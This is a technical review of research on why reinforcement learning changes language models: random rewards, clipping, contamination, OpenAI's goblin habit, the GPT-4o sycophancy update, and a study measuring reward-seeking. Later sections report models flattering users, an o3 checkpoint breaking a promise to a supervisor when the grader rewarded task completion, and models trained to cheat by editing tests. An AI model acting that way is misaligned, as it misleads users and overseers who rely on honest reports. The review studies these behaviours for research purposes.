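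A policy can change even when the average update is zero, because each run makes random updates that can accumulate. Different runs may therefore produce very different policies. Researchers have to explain both what changes the policy and why those changes improve its answers.

### Clipping

Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping rule turns random rewards into a consistent push. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and GRPO clips each token separately. In their setup, the program made eight updates with each batch of answers. After the first of these updates, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one can leave the band from 0.8 to 1.2, and the average push on the token then depends on that ratio:

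- Between 0.8 and 1.2, the pushes from rewarded and unrewarded answers cancel.
- Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward push from rewarded answers but keeps the downward push from unrewarded ones, so the token's probability tends to fall.
- Below 0.8, clipping removes the downward push and keeps the upward one, so the probability tends to rise.

Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. If a token has probability 0.85, its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping can only push this token up. A token with probability 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so an increase of just over 0.004 is enough to trigger a downward push. Shao and colleagues infer that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. This does not follow from the example alone, because the rare token can also fall below its lower limit of 0.016 and be pushed back up.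 But they also found that the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose during training with clipping and stayed about the same without it.

One such habit, writing Python code, is useful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. If each kind of answer had stayed equally accurate, that shift would have raised the overall score to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%, a gain of 10 points, which is about half the gain from random rewards.

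Shao and colleagues tested the role of code by making models begin every answer by saying they would use Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. They also trained Qwen with rewards given only to answers without Python. Rewarding use of the answer box then stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score, so code cannot be the whole explanation.

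#### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping directly by turning it off in three ways. They deleted the clipping term, enlarged the batch used for each update, or collected fewer answers at a time. The last two methods leave only one update per batch of answers, so no ratio can leave the band and trigger clipping. Random rewards consistently improved the model across several seeds with clipping, but produced no meaningful improvement on average without it.

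Two of the three methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so those models may have stayed the same because they received less training. Deleting the clipping term avoids this confounder, but the results then varied greatly between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, from June 2025. They present clipping more firmly as the explanation in the revised version of February 2026.

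In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same main hyperparameters but different training software. Their unclipped runs often improved, while clipped runs could get worse. They also trained a version of Llama without clipping, and its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before training became unstable and the score collapsed. Random rewards can therefore help without clipping, though clipping may still make improvement more likely in some setups.

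Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too weak to matter. It affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because with random rewards the ordinary part is noise that averages zero, whereas a small push in a constant direction adds up. If the noise were independent from one update to the next, the accumulated effect of a steady push one-seventeenth its size would match that of the noise after about 17² = 289 updates. Shao and colleagues trained for longer than that. However, Chen and colleagues' calculation gives only an upper limit on the push from clipping, so it doesn't show whether the push is large enough to matter.

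### Contamination

Wu, Zhang and colleagues think that Qwen was trained on test problems before reinforcement learning began, which is called *contamination*. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Neither model could complete any problem from LiveMathBench, a newer set. These results are strong evidence of contamination.

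Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fit this explanation. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones, written after the model's release. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised its score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, the rewards that did not depend on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so the small changes could be noise.

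To test Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems it could not have memorized, Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained it on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, such as long chains of fractions and powers. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. The researchers conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memorization, not from Qwen's mathematical strength.

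The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Besides being novel, long decimal arithmetic differs from competition problems in requiring exact calculation, and accuracy falls as the expressions get longer, so a model that is strong on MATH-500 may be weak here. Writing Python without running it may also help less on this task. The lack of a gain is therefore compatible with all three explanations.

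Contamination cannot explain every case either, because Mao and colleagues saw large gains in some runs on newly generated problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewards unrelated to correctness helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, but not on the other tasks tested. The model almost never wrote code, so code reasoning cannot explain those gains.

Even on MATH-500, contamination alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the model had memorized the answers before reinforcement learning and something must have made it use them more. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Clipping could contribute to this switch if the model is already more likely to retrieve an answer than to reason. A contaminated model might therefore improve because of both contamination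 and clipping.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues offer a different reason why some models benefit. They suggest that random rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are correct, since there are fewer wrong answers to reward by accident. For a group of G answers, n of them correct, they add up how much credit a correct reward would give to the correct answers, and how much of it a random reward takes away on average:

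expected loss of credit = n(G − n)/G

Credit here means an answer's reward minus the group's average reward. With 16 answers, the expected loss of credit is 4 if 8 are correct, 3 if 12 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. The variance of this loss shrinks in the same proportion, which may explain why training was smoother for models that started with high accuracy.

But the formula gives the same loss of 3 for four correct answers as for 12, so total damage falls as the model gets stronger only when it is right more than half the time. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model's losses come more from failing to reward correct answers than from rewarding wrong ones. A larger problem is that n(G − n)/G is also the total credit that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards remove all of it on average, however strong the model is. The argument can explain why random rewards disrupt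 a strong model less, but not why they improve it.

The experimental evidence is more persuasive than the formula. Ordinary Llama models had got worse with random rewards, so Chen and colleagues tried a stronger Llama model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not improve as much. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated and improved little, while two stronger models improved steadily at first on the same problems.

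Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain the gains. Their stronger Llama is a poor test of this, because they report that both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. It also differs from ordinary Llama in reasoning style, and they allowed it longer answers, so its strength is only one of several possible explanations for the difference in results.

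### Two learners with identical answers and rewards

A stronger model normally writes better answers during training, so it also learns from better answers. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it trains on, Mao and colleagues used two *checkpoints*, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one was saved at the end of general pretraining, and the later one after training on another five billion tokens of more selective text, some of it aimed at particular tasks.

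Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to generated arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets, in a two-by-two design. Within each set, the two learners received the same answers and the same random rewards, and the weights added for training started from identical values. Each set had 16 paired runs of 500 updates. The last column below is calculated from the two before it and the starting score, and shows how much the result depends on a single run.

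| Answers written by | Learner | Starting score | Best final score | Mean gain | Mean gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 | +0.4 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 | +11.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from both sets of answers, by an average of 3.9 points with the earlier checkpoint's answers and 10.8 with its own. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both learners, so it cannot explain this difference. Chen and colleagues' account might still explain why both learners gained more from the later checkpoint's answers. But even the later checkpoint started at only 13.5%, far below the level at which their formula favours a stronger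 model.

The evidence for a difference between learners is much stronger with the later checkpoint's answers than with the earlier checkpoint's. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, one run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The standard error of the mean is at least 4.1 points, so this result could easily be due to chance. With the later checkpoint's own answers, the advantage barely depends on the best run.

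#### Random tokens in place of questions

Mao and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt matter. They took a checkpoint trained on 45 billion more tokens, which scored 20.5%, and replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. One arm kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format, while the other used an entirely random prompt. They trained each arm with random rewards for 500 steps, using 32 seeds.

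The best run with the instruction finished at 68.5%, while every recorded score without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. So a model can improve greatly without correct rewards or even real questions, as long as the prompt tells it what kind of task to attempt. Perhaps training made the model apply the requested format or method more reliably. Mao and colleagues suggest that it may only have learned a better way of producing answers it could already find.

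A convincing comparison needs the number of runs that improved, because the 68.5% figure does not show how often this happens. Even if the instruction made no difference, the best of the 64 runs would be one with the instruction half the time. If no run without the instruction finished above 23%, at least six of the 32 runs with it would have to do so for a two-sided permutation test to be significant at the 0.05 level.

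### Best runs and average gains

The best result tends to rise with the number of runs, as it does in a hyperparameter search. Comparing the best result from each condition is particularly misleading when the conditions have different numbers of runs. In a survey of OLMo checkpoints, Mao and colleagues used four seeds per checkpoint for correct rewards and eight for random ones, which gave random rewards more chances of an unusually good result.

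Choosing the best run also reintroduces the information that random rewards were supposed to exclude, because someone has to mark the test answers to find out which policy scored 80%. Mao and colleagues require in their proof that no training or selection decision use the checker, and they define a model's potential as its expected result over runs. By that definition, the relevant figure is the mean gain of 4.5 points.

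When the later checkpoint from the two-by-two experiment wrote fresh answers throughout training, random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but that mean does not describe a typical run. Four runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, gains of 45 points or more. The mean implies that the other four changed by an average of between −6 and +4 points. A developer who trained once would probably see either a large improvement or almost none.

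Because results vary so much between runs, comparisons between checkpoints are unreliable. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage of training, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. It exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints, which did not include the one in the random-token experiment. With half the runs gaining about 54 points and half gaining nothing, the standard error of an eight-run mean would be about 10 points. Some of the differences between checkpoints may therefore come from variation between runs, and the largest of the 12 means is probably an overestimate.

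### Applying a result to another model or test

The effect of rewarding correctness, measured against random rewards, has varied enormously:

| Starting model | Test | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 21.4 | 29.1 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, early in pretraining | Generated arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B, end of pretraining | Generated arithmetic | 4.3 | 79.5 | 75.2 |

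The Qwen row differs from the others in its test and training setup as well as its starting model. The two OLMo rows share a task, an architecture and a training procedure, so they show more clearly that the reward's effect depends on the starting model. The checkpoint from early in pretraining learned little from either reward, while the one from the end learned from correct rewards but hardly at all from random ones. Differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the 75-point gap, since every run with correct rewards at the later checkpoint finished between 61.5% and 90.5%.

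A reward that works on Qwen therefore needs testing on other model families before anyone can call it generally good. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that use little or no correct feedback. One rewards agreement among the model's own answers, and the other trains on a single example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve models from other families. Testing several models from one family would not have revealed this, because related models tended to respond alike.

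Testing other models does not remove the need to test on new problems. If a reward only makes Qwen retrieve memorized solutions, Qwen will improve on an older benchmark but not on new problems. The new problems should resemble the old ones in subject and difficulty. Otherwise, as with the random arithmetic, a researcher cannot tell whether the gain disappeared because the problems were new or because their difficulty was different.

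#### Placebo rewards

In the summary of its 2026 conference version, *Spurious Rewards* recommends using uninformative rewards as diagnostic controls, much like placebos in a drug trial. A random-reward arm gives the model the same prompts, algorithm and number of training steps as the main arm, but no information about which answers are correct, so it shows how much the model improves without that information. An arm that rewards using the answer box also shows how much of a gain comes from following the format.

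Coin flips are an imperfect placebo because they cause updates on questions that would produce none under correct rewards. When all 16 answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, correct rewards are identical and GRPO makes no update from that group. Coin flips almost always give such a group a mixture of rewards, so it does produce an update. Shuffling the correct rewards within each group would be a closer match. It would preserve the number of rewarded answers in each group, but the rewards would no longer depend on which answers were correct. The shuffled rewards would still carry information about which questions the model finds very easy or impossible, so comparing them with coin flips would also show whether that information matters.

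Placebo arms need repeated runs as much as any other arm, because a single OLMo run with random rewards might have gained more than 60 points or nothing.

### Separating the remaining explanations

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. An informative experiment would vary contamination and clipping independently and measure model strength in the same runs. Repeating any one study with more seeds would not settle the question.

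OLMo is a suitable model because its training data are public. Researchers could write new mathematics problems and divide them at random into halves A and B. They would then continue pretraining two copies of the model, adding A's problems and solutions to one copy's data and B's to the other's. Each copy would have trained on only one half, so differences in difficulty between the halves would cancel out. The researchers would then train both copies with random rewards on unrelated problems, using clipping in some runs but not others and the same number of updates in every run.

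If contamination is responsible, scores should rise mainly on the half of the problems each model has seen. If clipping is responsible, they should rise mainly in the clipped runs. If model strength matters, scores should rise on new problems too, and more in subjects where the model was already usually right. Problems the model has seen will also be easier for it, so researchers should compare seen and new problems with similar starting scores.

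The test of contamination would take relatively little compute, because each policy answers both halves and much of the variation between seeds cancels. Testing the effect of clipping requires comparing separate runs. If results vary as much as they did across the eight OLMo runs, with a standard deviation of about 29 points, detecting a 20-point effect with 80% power would take about 33 runs with clipping and 33 without. Shao and colleagues needed 24 hours on eight GPUs per run, so these 66 runs would take roughly 12,700 GPU-hours. The results could well support more than one explanation. For instance, if scores rose only on familiar problems and only with clipping, then clipping would be making the model use answers it had memorized.

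## 2025–2026: explaining behaviour when a training run cannot be repeated

The proposed test of clipping would need 66 runs and about 12,700 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used newer chips and up to 16,000 GPU-hours for a single run in its main comparisons, and 100,000 for its largest run. Detecting an effect as large as the standard deviation between runs takes 16 runs per arm, by the earlier power calculation. At 100,000 GPU-hours per run, the two arms would use 3.2 million GPU-hours, about eight times as much as that paper's whole study.

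Developers of large models often have only one full run for each setup. Cost is probably the main reason, but developers may also notice a behaviour only after release, when the next model is already in training, and each release usually combines many changes. To explain the behaviour, they have to rely on records of the run, comparisons between released models and cheaper experiments.

### OpenAI's goblins

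OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation, into why the company's models had started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used to train "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. It based this conclusion on several observations, each of which leaves some other explanation open.

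#### The rise after GPT-5.1

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Because this comparison used live traffic, it would reflect any change in who was using ChatGPT or what they asked, as well as the change of model. OpenAI checked these two words because a safety researcher had already come across them, so they were more likely than most words to show an increase. GPT-5.1 also differed from its predecessor in many ways, so the comparison does not identify a particular design choice as the cause.

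Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that some users had noticed the habit for at least a year, and OpenAI accepts that it may be older than GPT-5.1. If it is, the later training amplified a habit that something else had started.

A word can still be rare after its use rises by 175%. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* reports that an outside tester spent about an hour with several GPT models and could not get them to bring up goblins in basic single-turn chats.

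#### Concentration in one personality

Mentions of goblins became more common again with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. This time OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Per response, the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy as elsewhere, since (66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78. If the increase had come from a general fashion for the word on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across ChatGPT's responses.

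The difference could still come from the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Nerdy's prompt included an instruction to use playful language, and OpenAI agrees that the prompt partly explains the quirkiness. The difference could also come from the users, because people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI could rule out this second explanation by giving the model the same questions with and without the prompt. But any remaining gap would combine the effect of the prompt's wording with the effect of whatever the model had learned to do when given that prompt.

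Changes over time are more informative. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions in the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881%, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in Default, and fell in Efficient and Professional. If Nerdy's prompt and users stayed much the same between the two models, neither can explain so large an increase, and a change in training is the likely cause.

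#### A reward that favoured creature words

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers containing either word higher. Comparing answers within a task matters because some tasks might lead the model to mention goblins and also produce high scores for unrelated reasons.

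OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If the reward neither favoured nor penalised creatures and the datasets were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because OpenAI chose the Nerdy reward after seeing that it stood out. With ten such neutral rewards, the chance that at least one would favour creatures in 16 or more of 21 datasets is about 12%. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because a reward for playful writing would plausibly favour goblins.

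The 76.2% figure also does not measure the size of the preference or show whether the reward responded to the word itself. Answers with goblins may have scored well because they were playful in other ways. Training would make goblins more common in either case, but the remedy would differ. If the reward favoured playfulness, a penalty on the word "goblin" might just make the model mention another creature. OpenAI could test this without any training by replacing each goblin with a neutral word and rescoring the answers.

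Rewards have produced similar verbal tics in smaller experiments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* used only the scores of a reward model, a network that rates answers, to train a language model to write stories.

 By the end of training, this 2026 study found the word "galactic" in almost all of the stories, whatever the prompt.

#### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

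The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it does not directly explain why goblins appeared in answers without the prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. To illustrate with invented figures, if mentions rose from 1% to 5% of answers with the prompt, they would rise from 0.02% to about 0.1% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

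Such transfer is plausible. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine a model's bad behaviour to prompts containing a special token, and found that other prompts could still elicit it. But the two rates would also rise together if every personality was affected by something else, such as another reward or training data with many goblins in it. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) studied how training for one trait changes others. In a 9-billion-parameter model, a large share of these side effects did not depend on which trait the training targeted.

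From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose about 40-fold in Nerdy but only 1.6-fold in Default, so the released models do not show the same proportional growth. The two comparisons differ in that one follows samples during training and the other compares two finished models in everyday use. Even so, if the habit transferred, much less of it reached the Default personality than the training samples suggest.

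#### GPT-5.5 and reused data

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins fell. The drop confirms that the prompt mattered, but not that the reward did, because GPT-5.4 was the same trained model before and after. GPT-5.5 then launched without Nerdy and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses excluded, so the Nerdy prompt cannot explain that increase.

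OpenAI suggests that reused data may have made the model mention goblins more often. Developers often use a model's own answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. If the reward made goblins more common in those answers, fine-tuning on them would make the model more likely to mention goblins again. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

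The search found goblin examples that GPT-5.5 could have imitated, but it does not show how much they contributed to the behaviour. It would help to know whether these examples were more common than in the data for earlier models. GPT-5.5 also started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so it may have trained with the same reward as well as the reused answers. Fine-tuning copies of one model with and without the creature examples would measure how much those examples contribute.

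OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words out of its training data and instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention the creatures. This is a sensible way to fix the problem, but if a later model mentions fewer goblins, that alone won't show which measure worked.

On this evidence, the reward is a likely cause of the increase in Nerdy and a plausible cause of the increase elsewhere. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, so the size of the reward's contribution is unknown.

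### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

A chatbot is *sycophantic* if it tries to please users at the expense of good advice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update included changes to how OpenAI used feedback from users, memory and fresher data.

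OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Its first explanation, given three days earlier and quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

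Going back to the previous version restored more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update had made them less balanced. But the rollback reversed every change in the update at once, so it does not show which changes were responsible.

It also does not show that the changes interacted. Each might have made the model slightly more sycophantic, and these effects might have added up. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so a change could look beneficial on its own and still make the model more sycophantic.

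A true interaction is also plausible. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary reward, and each of two new rewards gives it 0.6 points. The answer still loses 0.4 points overall with either new reward alone, but it gains 0.2 with both, so training starts to favour it. To find out which explanation is right, OpenAI would need to measure sycophancy in models trained with each change alone and in models trained with all but one of the changes.

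OpenAI had also run an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such a test can compare two policies only on what it measures, in this case ratings, preferences and usage, and users may well give flattering answers a thumbs-up. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

### Branching from a shared checkpoint

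A developer who cannot repeat a whole run may be able to repeat the end of it. She saves a checkpoint, including the optimizer's record of past updates, makes several copies and continues training them with one design choice changed in half of them. If a full run takes 100,000 GPU-hours and the branches start when it is 90% complete, each branch takes 10,000. Six branches, three with the change and three without, would take 60,000 GPU-hours, less than one more full run.

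Branching would suit the goblin question. OpenAI could train copies of a checkpoint from before the rise in mentions, keeping the Nerdy reward in half of them and removing it from the others. If goblin mentions in answers without the Nerdy prompt rose only in the copies that kept the reward, the transfer explanation would be well supported. If they rose equally in both groups, something else in training would be responsible. A program can count a word in millions of answers, so evaluation noise would be small even for a rare habit.

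The result would show the reward's effect from that checkpoint onwards. A late branch can miss effects that arise early in training, and removing a reward after the model has learned a habit may not remove the habit.

The branches also share most of their history, so the differences between them understate the variation between separate runs. Comparing arms from the same checkpoint cancels any effect of that history that is equal in both, but the effect of the reward may depend on the history too, much as the effect of random rewards depended on which OLMo checkpoint training began from. If the developer has two or three separate runs, branching from each would help to check this.

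### Smaller runs and fitted curves

Researchers can also compare design choices in short runs and use the results to predict how a long one will turn out. Khatri and colleagues did this for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics problems. They tested individual choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a setup called ScaleRL, and then tested its components in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they trained ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours.

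They predicted performance by fitting this curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems solved after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the starting share. A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. A design choice can therefore raise the ceiling or help the run approach the same ceiling faster.

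In a short trial, a faster setup can look better than one with a higher ceiling. In the invented example below, both setups start at 20% and have B = 1. The fast setup has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 65% but takes 6,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

| Compute in GPU-hours | Fast setup | Slow setup |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35% | 31% |
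| 4,000 | 40% | 38% |
| 16,000 | 47% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 62% |

The curves cross at 6,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who stopped the comparison at 4,000 would choose the wrong setup for a long run. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice. Smaller batches looked better at first but levelled off at a lower performance, and allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but eventually gave better results.

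#### Removing components from ScaleRL

In their *leave-one-out* runs, Khatri and colleagues reverted one component of ScaleRL at a time to its original setting. Most of these versions had similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. For example, reverting to DAPO, an older loss function, lowered the efficiency parameter B from 2.01 to 1.77 with little change in the ceiling.

A component's importance depended on the rest of the setup. Adding 32-bit precision for the network's final layer to the baseline raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing it from ScaleRL made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model, but reduced performance in a larger model with a different architecture. The same kind of interaction makes adding components to PPO give different answers from removing them. Khatri and colleagues kept the 32-bit calculation because it might prevent instability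 in other settings.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* estimated run-to-run variation by training ScaleRL three times. The fitted ceiling varied by at most ±0.015, and the paper adopted 0.02 as its margin of error. This margin is rather small for comparing two single runs. If the three ceilings were evenly spaced, 0.015 apart, their standard deviation would be 0.015 and the difference between two runs would have a standard error of about 0.021. Two runs of the same setup would then differ by more than 0.02 about a third of the time.

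The 0.09 gain from 32-bit precision is well outside that range, although the baseline was less stable than ScaleRL and may have varied more. The differences in efficiency are less certain, because Khatri and colleagues had difficulty estimating a margin of error for B.

#### How far a curve can predict

For the 100,000 GPU-hour run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out about the first 1,500. The fitted curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, or 0.74 if the fit began at 5,000 GPU-hours.

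A close fit does not settle that choice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the levelling-off typically appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. It fitted both Khatri and colleagues' curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both matched the observed training almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the observed compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

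A curve also describes only the behaviour that the researcher measured. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, scores on other tests stopped improving while accuracy on problems like those in training kept rising. A curve fitted to accuracy would not have predicted the goblin mentions either. A developer could fit a curve to their rate, but the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues saw in more capable agents suggest that some behaviours will not follow a smooth curve.

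### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Researchers can investigate a trained model's reasons for acting without repeating the reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies *reward-seeking*, a model's tendency to do what it believes the grader rewards. The *grader* is the automated process that scores the model's answers. When the grader rewards what users and developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that is trying to do what they want.

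To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that made opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, and users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

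gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users do not − rate when users prefer them and the grader does not

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over users'. The documents have to give the grader and users opposing preferences, because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may attribute the same ones to users. Højmark and colleagues found this problem in earlier trials. For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

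They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. Six pairs of authorities, three coding habits and two directions required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gaps in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, all the gaps should have grown.

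Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| What the documents claimed | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
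| Difference in points | 16 | 78 |

Within each column, the two copies started from the same checkpoint and differed in their documents, so this is a controlled comparison of beliefs. The comparison between columns is weaker because it follows one training run over time. There was no second run to test whether the increase would happen again, and no arm with a different reward to test which part of the training caused it. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of an increase comes from a single run.

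They found a similar pattern in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. These results make a connection between reinforcement learning and reward-seeking more credible, but each again comes from a comparison with one trained model.

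#### The repeat-run check

Most of the reported rates come from one fine-tuned copy per condition. To see how much these rates might vary, Højmark and colleagues repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with a different random selection of documents each time. The five copies used comprehensions in 82% to 86% of their answers. With roughly 200 to 245 usable answers per copy, evaluation noise alone would produce a range of about 6 points, so the results show no sign of additional variation from fine-tuning. Variation of a few points could still matter for the smaller gaps, though not much for the gap of 78 points.

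The check probably underestimates the variation, because any two of the five selections shared 81% to 84% of their documents. The researchers also used an earlier version of their training procedure. They repeated only the fine-tuning, so the check does not measure how much reward-seeking would vary between full reinforcement learning runs. The intervals they report for their main results do not include that variation either.

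#### Limits of the method

Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training procedure extensively before the method worked reliably. If a new model shows no gap, it may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. Models did not always recall the documents in more complex tasks, and more capable models might realize that someone had altered their beliefs. The fine-tuning could also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers did not test broadly for this on unrelated tasks.

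The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified that authority correctly. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

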